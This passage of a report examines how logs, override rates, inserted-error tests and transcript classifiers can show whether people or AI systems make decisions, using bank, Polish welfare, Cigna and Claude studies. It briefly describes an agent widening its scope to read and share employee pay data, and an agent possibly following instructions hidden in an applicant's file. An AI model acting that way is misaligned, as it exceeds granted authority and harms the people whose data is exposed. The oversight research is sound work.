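Even a perfect record of what caused an action might not show who authorised it. Suppose a manager tells the bank's agent to decide all van loans under $20,000, and the same morning an officer asks it to summarise a batch of files for review. The driver's file falls under both instructions. If the agent then refuses the loan, it has either used the manager's authority or exceeded the officer's request, and the log may be identical in both cases.

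Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a general version of this point. If nothing in the log depends on which delegation led to each event, then with two delegations and at least two events, more than one pairing of events with delegations always fits the same log. The paper's six-event example doesn't illustrate this, because its two supposedly different pairings are the same, but the proof doesn't rely on the example.

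The proof follows almost directly from its assumption, and real logs often contain clues, such as user names and times, that help link events to a delegation. In Mishra and Sharad's simulations, grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's events when agents worked through several tools in parallel, and 4% when they retried often. It worked much better when each delegation produced one connected trace. A method that combined traces, times and users had a median recovery rate of 100%, but that measure doesn't account for events wrongly included from other delegations.

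Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, set four requirements for a log from which an analyst could recover everything done under a delegation:

1. Every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation it belongs to. The refusal would carry the identifier of the manager's instruction, even if the agent issued it days later.
2. The log records authority separately from cause. One delegation may cover many unconnected traces, and one trace may include actions under several delegations.
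3. The log records how authority passes on. If the agent hands the credit check to a second agent, an analyst can follow the check back to the manager.
4. Different systems use the same terms for actions and for the things they affect, so that one search covers the lending database, the email system and everything else.

An ordinary session number isn't enough to track a delegation, because one delegation may run over several sessions and agents. Adding a delegation number to each event works only if someone controls who can issue the numbers and the log distinguishes actions that nobody delegated from those whose delegation record is missing. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches the delegation number to each call. In a small trial, it added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to at least 95% of calls. It recovered delegations perfectly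 in simulations, but this was guaranteed by design because the gateway also supplied the correct answers used to check the results. It cannot record actions that bypass it.

Their shared vocabulary has four basic verbs (read, write, share and invoke), so saving a draft refusal and setting the driver's status to "refused" could both count as writes. To measure decisions, the bank would have to mark which writes are binding.

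With that addition, the bank could watch for an agent that gradually does more under the same authority. In Mishra and Sharad's example, an agent asked to summarise quarterly sales goes on to read a table of employees' pay and share a breakdown in a widely read channel. Their proposed check flags a delegation when the agent starts using a new kind of action or data without anyone approving a wider scope. If the bank's agent had only written summaries for the officer, its first refusal of an application under that delegation would stand out. The check would not show whether the agent had misread the request or followed instructions hidden in an applicant's file.

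A delegation identifier also records only authority that somebody knowingly gave, so it would not reveal deference.

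## Overrides, edits and review time in workflow logs

People who defer to an AI keep their formal authority, so their deference shows only in what they do with the AI's proposals. Workflow logs record much of this behavior, but some of the most useful evidence comes from tests that the bank must add itself.

### Five measures of review

Suppose the bank's AI now recommends an outcome and drafts a letter for each of 10,000 applications a month. A standing rule closes 2,000 of them without an officer's review, much as some programmers let coding agents act without asking. Officers review the other 8,000. The log records when each case opened on an officer's screen, which documents the officer opened, what they changed and when they decided. The table defines five measures, with invented figures for one month.

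| Measure | Formula | One month |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Proposals officers changed or rejected ÷ proposals officers reviewed | 160 ÷ 8,000 = 2% |
| Edit size | Words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the AI's draft | 12 ÷ 300 = 4% for the median letter |
| Escalation rate | Cases officers sent to a senior colleague ÷ cases officers reviewed | 80 ÷ 8,000 = 1% |
| Review time | Time of decision − time the case opened − idle time | Median of 40 seconds |
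| Evidence-opening rate | Cases where the officer opened the applicant's file before deciding ÷ cases officers reviewed | 2,400 ÷ 8,000 = 30% |

The override rate depends heavily on which cases reach an officer. If the bank moved another 4,000 easy applications to the standing rule, officers might still make 160 overrides among the 4,000 that remained. The override rate would then double to 4%, although officers were deciding fewer cases. An analyst should therefore always report the share of cases that officers reviewed, currently 80%, next to the override rate.

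The size of an edit does not reliably show whether a loan officer made a decision. An officer can reverse the outcome by changing "refuse" to "approve" in a 300-word letter, or rewrite half the letter in a kinder tone without making any decision about the loan. It is better to log changes to the outcome, amount, interest rate and stated reason as separate events, and to use word counts only for other edits.

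Escalations are worth counting because an officer who sends a hard case to a senior colleague has exercised some judgement, even if the colleague then accepts the AI's proposal. But escalations also fall when managers discourage them or when the AI gets better at hard cases.

Short review times are more informative than long ones. At 250 words a minute, an officer reads about 170 words in 40 seconds, the median review time. The van driver's file holds 20,000 words and the AI's summary about 600, so an officer who took 40 seconds can't have read the file and probably didn't finish the summary. An officer who took ten minutes may have read carefully or may have been on the phone. If officers approve cases in batches, the analyst has to divide the time spent on each batch by the number of cases in it.

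It is easy to record whether the officer opened the evidence, and this is often more useful than review time. In 70% of the invented cases, the officer saw only what the AI included in its summary. They could have caught a contradiction in the summary, but not the omission of the driver's hospital letter. Opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it, and an officer who opens it after clicking "approve" has not used it to decide.

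### What a 2% override rate can mean

As in the earlier example of two loan officers, a careful reviewer and a careless one can both overturn 2% of proposals. The AI's own error rate makes the figure harder still to interpret. Let *e* be the share of proposals in which the AI errs, *c* the share of those errors that officers catch, and *f* the share of correct proposals that officers wrongly change. Then:

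override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The log gives only the left-hand side of the equation, and many combinations of values on the right-hand side produce 2%. The table shows three of them for the bank's 8,000 reviewed cases. The last column shows what would happen if the bank secretly added 100 errors.

| Situation | AI errors | Overrides | AI errors missed | Inserted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
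| AI errs in 2% of cases, officers catch every error | 160 | 160 | 0 | 100 |
| AI errs in 10% of cases, officers catch a fifth of the errors | 800 | 160 | 640 | About 20 |
| AI errs in 10% of cases, officers reject 2% of proposals at random | 800 | 160 | About 784 | About 2 |

In the first situation, the AI is accurate and the officers are excellent reviewers. In the second, officers approve mistaken decisions on 640 applications a month. The third could easily arise if managers thought a very low override rate looked suspicious and told officers to reach 2%.

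Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. If the override rate falls from 5% to 2% over a year, the AI may have improved, the officers may be checking less, or both.

### Inserting known errors

The bank can estimate the catch rate *c* by planting 100 known errors among the AI's proposals and counting how many the officers correct. Officers who catch every error will correct all 100, while those who catch a fifth will correct about 20, a difference very unlikely to be hidden by chance. If officers correct 20, their true catch rate is probably between 13% and 29%. Dividing the 2% override rate by those figures gives an estimated AI error rate of roughly 7% to 15%.

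That calculation assumes that nearly all the ordinary overrides corrected real mistakes. The bank can check this by also including proposals it knows are correct and counting how many the officers wrongly change. A test with ten errors would usually separate perfect review from very weak review, but even a test with 100 would often be too small to distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 70% one.

The estimate also depends on which errors the bank inserts. Officers who notice a misplaced decimal point may miss an omitted letter, so it is best to use errors the AI has made. The bank should include both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals and report results for each separately, because officers may be much better at catching one than the other.

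Tests on live cases could harm applicants. To prevent this, the bank should establish the right outcome in advance, and its software should restore that outcome, whatever the officer clicked, before the bank takes any binding action on the case. This safeguard would fail in the workflow from the earlier agent log, where the system recorded the refusal before the officer saw the letter. Altered copies of closed applications are safer, though an officer who looks for the applicant in another system may discover the test. In a hospital, where staff may act on an instruction within minutes, altered copies of closed cases are probably the only acceptable choice.

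Officers should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. The bank should spread the errors out, because if the AI makes only 160 errors a month, adding 100 among 8,000 cases increases the number officers see by more than 60% and may make them unusually watchful. Afterwards, the bank has to remove the test cases from its lending statistics and from any data it uses to train the AI.

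An audit sample can find errors that nobody thought to insert. Suppose a second officer decides 400 of the approved cases again without seeing the AI's recommendation. If the first officers caught every error, the audit should find none, and if they caught a fifth of the errors, it should find about 33. But two careful officers may disagree about whether a missed payment matters without either being wrong. Inserted errors avoid this problem only because the bank chooses cases with a clear right answer. Neither method is very good at measuring who decides the cases on which reasonable people disagree.

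### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

Low override rates were a concern well before language models. In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight from existing records, and a counsellor interviewed the person and entered the other sixteen. The software assigned about a third of unemployed people to the third profile, which excluded them from most job programmes, and nobody could appeal.

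Counsellors could change the computed profile, but according to a 2015 letter from the labour ministry, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Later research put the share below 4%. The ministry also found that 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once, but a counsellor in that group could easily have changed one profile and accepted more than 200. At the overall rate, a counsellor who profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, would have changed about 1.4 profiles.

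Disagreeing also took more effort than agreeing. A counsellor who changed a profile had to write a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. The low override rate may partly reflect time pressure and fear of scrutiny, so it doesn't establish that the counsellors thought the profiles were right.

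It doesn't establish that the software made the decisions either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors used a lot of discretion before the software calculated anything. For example, the list of reasons someone might struggle to find work didn't include homelessness, so counsellors chose a substitute such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Some made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the automated score. People had also set the points for each answer in advance, which partly determined every outcome.

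A log that kept only the computed profile and the final profile would miss changes to the inputs, so an analyst also needs the input history. If a counsellor enters one answer, sees the result, changes the answer and accepts the new profile, the log will record no override even though the counsellor changed the outcome. A loan officer could do the same by relabelling a missed payment as a medical emergency before the AI scores the file.

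Staff also used the same tool in very different ways. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. In an official evaluation, 44% called the tool useless for their everyday work. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all affected how well staff could oversee it. A national override rate could therefore hide differences between offices in whether people made the decisions. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the legislation behind the system in 2018, and the government stopped using it the following year.

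### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. A doctor who used to work at Cigna estimated that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. Figures from Cigna's internal records, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in 2023, show that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims under PxDx over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

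These were ordinary management records. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases they had handled. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. In July 2023, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* says that the system covers about 50 tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and matches codes without using algorithms or AI. Cigna says the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and that physicians can correct the code or appeal. It also says that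 its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but it gives no review time of its own.

The 94% and the 1.2 seconds can both be right, because the software paid 94% of claims without a doctor, while the 1.2 seconds applies to the denials. If 6% of claims also failed the check in those two months, 300,000 denials would imply about 5 million claims. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna gives the override rate, which would be the share of claims failing the check that a doctor chose to pay.

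The doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, so they can hardly have been making individual medical decisions. The software wasn't necessarily making them either, because it applied a list that people had written. In 2014, Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in a company presentation that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. A log of individual reviews would not include that decision about thousands of future claims.

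Appeals are a weak check on such a system. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, lost, and won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case seven months after the test. If a bank's applicants were equally reluctant to appeal, the bank would badly underestimate its errors by counting every unappealed refusal as correct.

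Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the courts have not settled whether its process was lawful. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case proceed and dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that the judge also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the system had not evaluated their claims. Patients apparently couldn't tell which process had handled their claims, whereas Cigna could look it up. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026).

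### Three proposals from 2026

Researchers have recently proposed several ways to record more about review. The simplest is to record what happened to each AI output, such as whether someone used it unchanged, edited it, rejected it or abandoned it. This would fill a gap in provider logs, which usually don't show what happens after the model answers.

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) uses task outcomes and records of calls and sessions to place groups of employees in five stages, from noticing an AI tool to embedding it in their work. Ordinary dashboards measure much less; Microsoft's, for example, counts anyone who has intentionally used Copilot once in the past 28 days as an active user. Young also cites a study by the monitoring company ActivTrak, which tracked more than 120,000 workers and found that 82% of AI users kept using it from quarter to quarter but only about 2% consistently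 embedded it in their work.

An officer who consults the AI on every file may still overrule it constantly, so heavy use alone does not show deference. Young has tested the method only on synthetic populations and describes its thresholds as unvalidated. The method also reports only on groups, so that it does not become a surveillance tool. A bank could use it to compare departments but not to identify an officer who had stopped opening files.

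Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes measuring an AI's raw accuracy, before anyone corrects its work, separately from the corrected accuracy of what the organisation finally delivers. If reviewers check everything and catch a share *c* of the errors:

corrected accuracy = raw accuracy + (1 − raw accuracy) × *c*

In Azevedo's worked example, the AI is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, which brings corrected accuracy to 90%. Azevedo calls this effect masking and measures it as corrected accuracy divided by raw accuracy, here 1.35. A manager who saw only the 90% might decide that the AI no longer needed reviewers, but without them accuracy would fall to 66.7%.

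The ratio would not solve the bank's 2% puzzle. With perfect review, accuracy rises from 98% to 100%, and with weak review it rises from 90% to 92%, so the ratio is about 1.02 in both cases. The raw accuracies differ, but a bank that counts only the errors its officers corrected will calculate a raw accuracy of 98% either way. The bank still needs inserted errors or an audit sample to find the true figure.

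Azevedo's framework is more useful for working out how much review a bank needs. The minimum share of cases to review is:

(target accuracy − raw accuracy) ÷ ((1 − raw accuracy) × *c*)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the bank wants 98% accuracy. Officers who catch 90% of the errors in the cases they review must review about 89% of cases. Officers who catch only a fifth of errors would miss the target even if they reviewed every case, so hiring more of them would not help. Azevedo tested the framework in synthetic simulations and on a reconstructed workflow the paper calls "semi-real," but not in a working loan department.

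*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes a richer record, which covers what a person hands over, what checking they do afterwards, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. For the van loan, a trace might record that the AI summarised the file and recommended a refusal, and that the officer opened the hospital letter, withdrew the refusal and decided the case personally. An override rate would count this the same as a refusal that an officer reversed at random.

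Chiatti and colleagues argue that the three parts should be read together, because someone who hands a lot over to the AI but quickly takes back control may oversee it better than someone who hands over little and checks nothing. They would also record time pressure, the stakes and how competent the person thinks the AI is. They have not yet implemented or validated these traces.

In a related experiment, 56 engineering students each watched seven short videos and inspected answers presented as the work of an AI. They then said how they would handle a similar task in future. In 59% of the 392 trials, they said they would use the AI and check its output, and in 12% they said they would delegate fully. Even when they reported high trust, they chose to keep some control 79% of the time.

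These responses are much more cautious than one might expect from the Polish override rate, but the students only had to say they would check. Students who saw answers with deliberately inserted errors were less willing to delegate, although the groups were small. The experiment did not measure what share of errors they would catch in real work.

The students' odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation also rose by about 22% with each task, even after adjusting for their trust in the AI. Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and either fatigue or growing comfort with the AI could explain it. Either could also affect loan officers, so a bank that inserts errors only during the first weeks of a new system, or only in the mornings, may overestimate how many its officers usually catch.

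## Classifying sessions by who made the decisions

A workflow log records what an officer did with a finished proposal. Many choices come earlier, while a person and an AI are still working out what to do, and often only the session transcript records them. Researchers could read a few hundred transcripts and note who made each choice. For hundreds of thousands, they can use a decision-attribution classifier, a model that lists the decisions in each transcript and assigns each one to the person or the AI.

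### From a transcript to two percentages

Anthropic built a classifier of this kind for its June 2026 study of Claude Code. The method has five steps:

1. Sample sessions. Anthropic took about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, dating from October 2025 to April 2026.
2. List the decisions. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each transcript and lists every meaningful decision in it.
3. Separate planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it).
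4. Assign each decision to the user or to Claude. Every session then has two numbers, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.
5. Combine the results. No researcher reads individual transcripts, and Anthropic's software releases only figures that cover a minimum number of different users.

Suppose one of the bank's developers uses Claude Code to write a program that sorts loan applications before the officers see them. The classifier might produce this list:

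| Decision | Kind | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sort applications into "likely yes", "unclear" and "likely no" | Planning | Developer |
| Start with van loans | Planning | Developer |
| Run the program every night | Planning | Developer |
| Call the program finished once it sorts last month's files without crashing | Planning | Claude |
| Write it in Python | Execution | Developer |
| Choose the software that reads scanned documents | Execution | Claude |
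| Name the columns in the results | Execution | Claude |
| Save the results as a spreadsheet | Execution | Claude |
| Treat a blank income field as zero income | Execution | Claude |

The developer made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%). The last row probably matters most to applicants, because a self-employed driver who leaves the income field blank will be put in "likely no", but the classifier gives that row the same weight as the column names.

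The percentages also depend on how the classifier lists the decisions. If it counts the blank-field rule as a planning decision, the developer's share of planning decisions falls to 60% and their share of execution decisions rises to 25%. If it lists six column names separately, the developer's share of execution decisions drops to 10%. Two percentages are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model with the same instructions.

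A classifier may also miss decisions that nobody discussed. The developer's choices are easy to find because the developer typed them, but the blank-field rule might be one line in several hundred lines of code that neither side mentioned. Missing such decisions would tend to understate the AI's share of the decisions.

### Who decides in Claude Code

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. The other 30% of planning decisions, which Claude made even with a person present and typing, may be more interesting to anyone looking for a shift toward AI making decisions.

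Anthropic also counted actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The classifier's results and the action counts move together, which is mildly reassuring because the classifier works from what the user and Claude wrote, while the action count comes from the structure of the session.

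But action counts can't replace the classifier. Each prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 12 for experts. Anthropic rated expertise partly on how precisely users framed their instructions. Claude may therefore work for a long time without help either because the user left the planning to it or because the user planned the work so well that Claude has little to ask about. Much of the gap between novices and experts reflects other differences, such as the type and value of the work. After adjusting for those, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% from bottom to top.

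Success rates may also indicate a shift, without anyone having to attribute individual decisions. In the study, novice sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Anthropic suggests that if this gap narrows over time, models may be starting to supply the judgement that users now bring.

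This is a good idea, but the expertise rating comes from the same transcript as the success rating. One of its signals is whether the user tends to correct Claude or the other way around. If a better model makes fewer mistakes for users to correct, some experts may be rated as intermediates, and the gap could change even if no one has handed over any judgement to Claude.

### Sessions with nobody at the keyboard

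The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns. It excludes sessions run through other companies' programming software, through Anthropic's kit for building agents, or in "headless" mode, where a user or program submits a single prompt and Claude runs until it finishes. Much of this use is automated, and Anthropic often can't see these sessions from start to finish. Anthropic says the excluded use is a substantial share of activity and that measuring it is a priority.

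Leaving out automated runs is reasonable in a study of how people work with Claude, but it is a serious problem for detecting a shift, because the more completely a company delegates a job, the more likely the job is to be missing from the data. Suppose a company runs 100 interactive sessions a day in which people make 70% of the planning decisions. It then automates half of them, and people make only 10% of the planning decisions in the automated runs. People's average share across all 100 falls to 40%, but it is still 70% in a study that covers only interactive sessions.

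Someone must still write the prompt for an automated run, and that prompt may determine many of the decisions in it. A careful count would include the decisions people made in advance, in the prompt, the configuration and the surrounding program. Whoever does the counting must also choose how many times to count each one, because a rule that a developer writes once and an agent applies on 10,000 nights could count as one decision by the developer or as 10,000.

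Anthropic's 70% and 20% are also averages over the whole seven months, so they don't show whether the division of labour changed. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. If people make a larger share of the planning decisions when they write a report than when they fix a bug, this shift alone could raise their average share.

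### Small choices made thousands of times

Execution decisions, such as the rule for blank income fields, can matter more than they seem to in one session, because a great many users leave them to the same few models.

A study by Amplifying shows how uniform Claude Code's tool choices can be. The researchers ran three Claude models, three times each, on four new software projects with 100 open-ended prompts covering 20 categories of programming tool. Among projects in the same programming language, all three models chose the same tool most often in 18 of the 20 categories. For automatically testing and releasing code, Claude Code chose GitHub Actions 94% of the time.

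Across many sessions, Claude's preference for GitHub Actions could determine which suppliers survive, but a classifier that scores one session at a time would record only minor execution decisions. GitHub Actions may well be a sensible choice, and human programmers also follow fashions.

An analyst could partly address this by having the classifier also judge the stakes of each decision, for example with the criticality and reversibility scales of Tomašev and colleagues. In the bank developer's session, perhaps two of the nine decisions would materially affect applicants, namely the developer's idea to sort applications into three groups and Claude's rule for blank fields. The AI's share of consequential decisions would then be 50%, but based on only two decisions. A bank would need to pool many sessions to get a meaningful figure, and the classifier would have to guess at consequences outside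 the transcript.

### What to check the classifier against

Anthropic compared some of its labels with telemetry that Claude Code records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that a classifier labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This is good evidence that the classifier can identify what a session was for. No automatic record shows who made a decision, so the same check can't validate the labels for who decided.

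Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models may miss the same undiscussed default. Agreement on a majority of sessions is also a weak standard for detecting a change of five percentage points.

Anthropic cautions that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels on a sample to serve as ground truth. A session of four turns at 2,400 words each contains nearly 10,000 words of output, and a labeler would also need to understand the code.

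People who took part in a session are better placed to judge who made the decisions in it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used participants to check a different judgement, a model's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own sessions, and a fifth estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. On average, the model's estimates fell within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because it rests on only 34 human estimates.

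A bank could do the same for decisions by showing the developer the classifier's list right after a session and asking who made each choice and whether anything was missing. The developer could correct the entry about running the program every night. But a developer who never noticed the blank-field rule can't report that Claude chose it, so a second engineer should also search the finished program for choices missing from the list. Checking even a few hundred sessions this way would let an analyst correct the overall percentages for classifier error.

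AI companies have less freedom to do this, because they have promised customers not to read most transcripts. For another study, of chats that included coaching and interpersonal advice, Anthropic had human raters check Claude's labels on conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. People who report bugs may not have typical sessions, but checking the labels on their conversations is better than not checking any.

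The privacy rules also limit what the results can show. If a company publishes a figure only when it covers, say, 100 different users, a bank with 40 loan officers will never appear separately, and neither will a single decision, however important. The bank could study its own sessions without such a threshold by reading a random sample of transcripts, if it tells its staff and handles applicants' data lawfully.

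### Why "automation" doesn't mean the AI decided

The Anthropic Economic Index, a much better-known measure, also uses a model to sort conversations by how people work with Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of interaction in two groups. Automation covers "directive" conversations, in which Claude completes a task with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", in which the user automates a task and gives Claude feedback as needed. Augmentation covers learning, working on a task together with Claude, and asking Claude for feedback on one's own work ("validation").

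These categories describe who did the work. They can easily point the wrong way about who made the choice, as four requests from a loan officer illustrate:

| What the officer does | Index category | Who chose the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to refuse, then has Claude write the letter | Directive (automation) | Officer |
| Tells Claude to decide the application and write the letter | Directive (automation) | AI |
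| Asks Claude to explain the policy on missed payments, then decides | Learning (augmentation) | Officer |
| Asks Claude to check a draft approval, then refuses because Claude objects | Validation (augmentation) | Mostly the AI |

If the bank's officers had Claude write their letters, automation would rise without any change in who makes the decisions. If they began checking every decision with Claude and adopting whatever it recommended, augmentation would rise even though they were no longer deciding.

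Anthropic (2026) gives the shares for four samples of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service:

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 55% |
| March 2025 | 42% | 55% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Automation overtook augmentation for the first time in August, but more than half of its apparent rise since March came from a change of classifier. Appel, McCrory and colleagues had classified the August sample with a newer Claude model. When they reran the August data with the older model, automation came to 45%, a rise of three points instead of seven, and augmentation probably still led. Directive conversations still rose significantly, so the trend wasn't just an artefact of the new classifier.

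Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in the next edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that new features such as persistent memory may have made usage more collaborative by November, but they still think the underlying trend is towards automation.

Movement between products makes such trends harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coding tasks moved from Claude.ai to the API between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because of the growth of Claude Code. If the people who delegate most leave Claude.ai first, automation there could fall while delegation overall rises. Automation was already much more common on the API, at 77% of business use in August 2025. That figure would include uses in which Claude makes no decisions, such as a bank's software sending it every file to summarize while the bank's officers make all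 the decisions.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes closer to measuring decisions. It rates Claude's autonomy in making decisions from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites, games and presentations score high because Claude has to choose among many possible versions.

Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) for 26 of the 31 types of output shown. The average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of it came from a different mix of outputs, and about two-thirds from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt.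 Among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, the difference was still 0.26 points, so the product seems to influence how much people delegate regardless of the model.

In chat and Cowork, types of output where Claude had more autonomy also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. This is about the best available evidence that token counts tell us something about delegation. But it compares averages for types of output, such as websites and translations, rather than one organisation's use over time.

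The autonomy scale also doesn't measure stakes. Someone who asks Claude to design a game for a child's birthday party leaves it a huge number of choices, hardly any of which matter. When an officer asks whether an applicant's income meets the bank's threshold, Claude has only one choice to make, but it may determine whether the driver gets a van.

### Handing over personal judgement

Many of the decisions people bring to chatbots are about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that people were handing over their judgement.

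The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a local forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the comment doesn't reflect what the person thinks, their action doesn't fit their values, even though they fully understood the situation.

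A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each problem:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user largely delegates actions or decisions that involve their values.

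The last two come closest to decisions passing from people to AI. In one pattern, users had the AI write complete romantic messages and tell them when to send each one, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They appeared to send the messages with little or no change, then came back for the next one.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without showing them to researchers. A small model first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It then wrote short descriptions of the behaviour, which Clio grouped by similarity and summarised without verbatim quotes.

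Reality distortion potential was the most common severe type, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe value judgement distortion potential and severe action distortion potential were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

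These figures are not rates of deference, since Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't necessarily disempowering. Their scale measures how much a person relies on the AI, not what is at stake. "Severe" action distortion potential means that the user outsources many decisions across different parts of life. Someone who asks once whether to leave a job, and does what the AI recommends, might well be rated only "mild", even if it was their most important decision that year. The researchers could also analyse only single conversations, so a person who asks for one decision in each of fifty chats may look independent in every one.

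The validation is better than for Claude Code because the researchers compared the model's ratings with human labels. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Very low rates are also sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 1,300 as severe, that would account for the whole 0.076%. The screening step also missed a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, which lowers the measured rates.

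The study also found that, among conversations on which users chose to submit feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This looks like the kind of shift that telemetry might reveal, but the trend was not measured in the random sample of 1.5 million conversations, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received a higher than usual share of thumbs-up ratings, so some of the increase could come from users becoming more likely to rate answers they like, even if they handed over no more judgement than before.

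Actualised action distortion, where the transcript contained evidence that the potential had become real, appeared in 0.018% of conversations. That would be 18,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Some users had sent a message that the AI drafted and later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think the figure is probably a lower bound, since it can include only people who realised that the choice had not been their own and told the chatbot.

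## When people adopt the AI's choice and call it their own

Some of the chatbot users who sent AI-written messages later realised that the choice had not been theirs. Many people who adopt an AI's choice probably never realise this. The log then records the choice as theirs, and they sincerely say it was, even though they would have chosen the opposite if the AI had favoured it.

A decision-attribution classifier could easily credit a person with a choice they adopted from the AI, and a low override rate might only mean that the AI gave good advice. To find out who made the decision, researchers have to vary which option the AI favours and see whether people's choices change with it.

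### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

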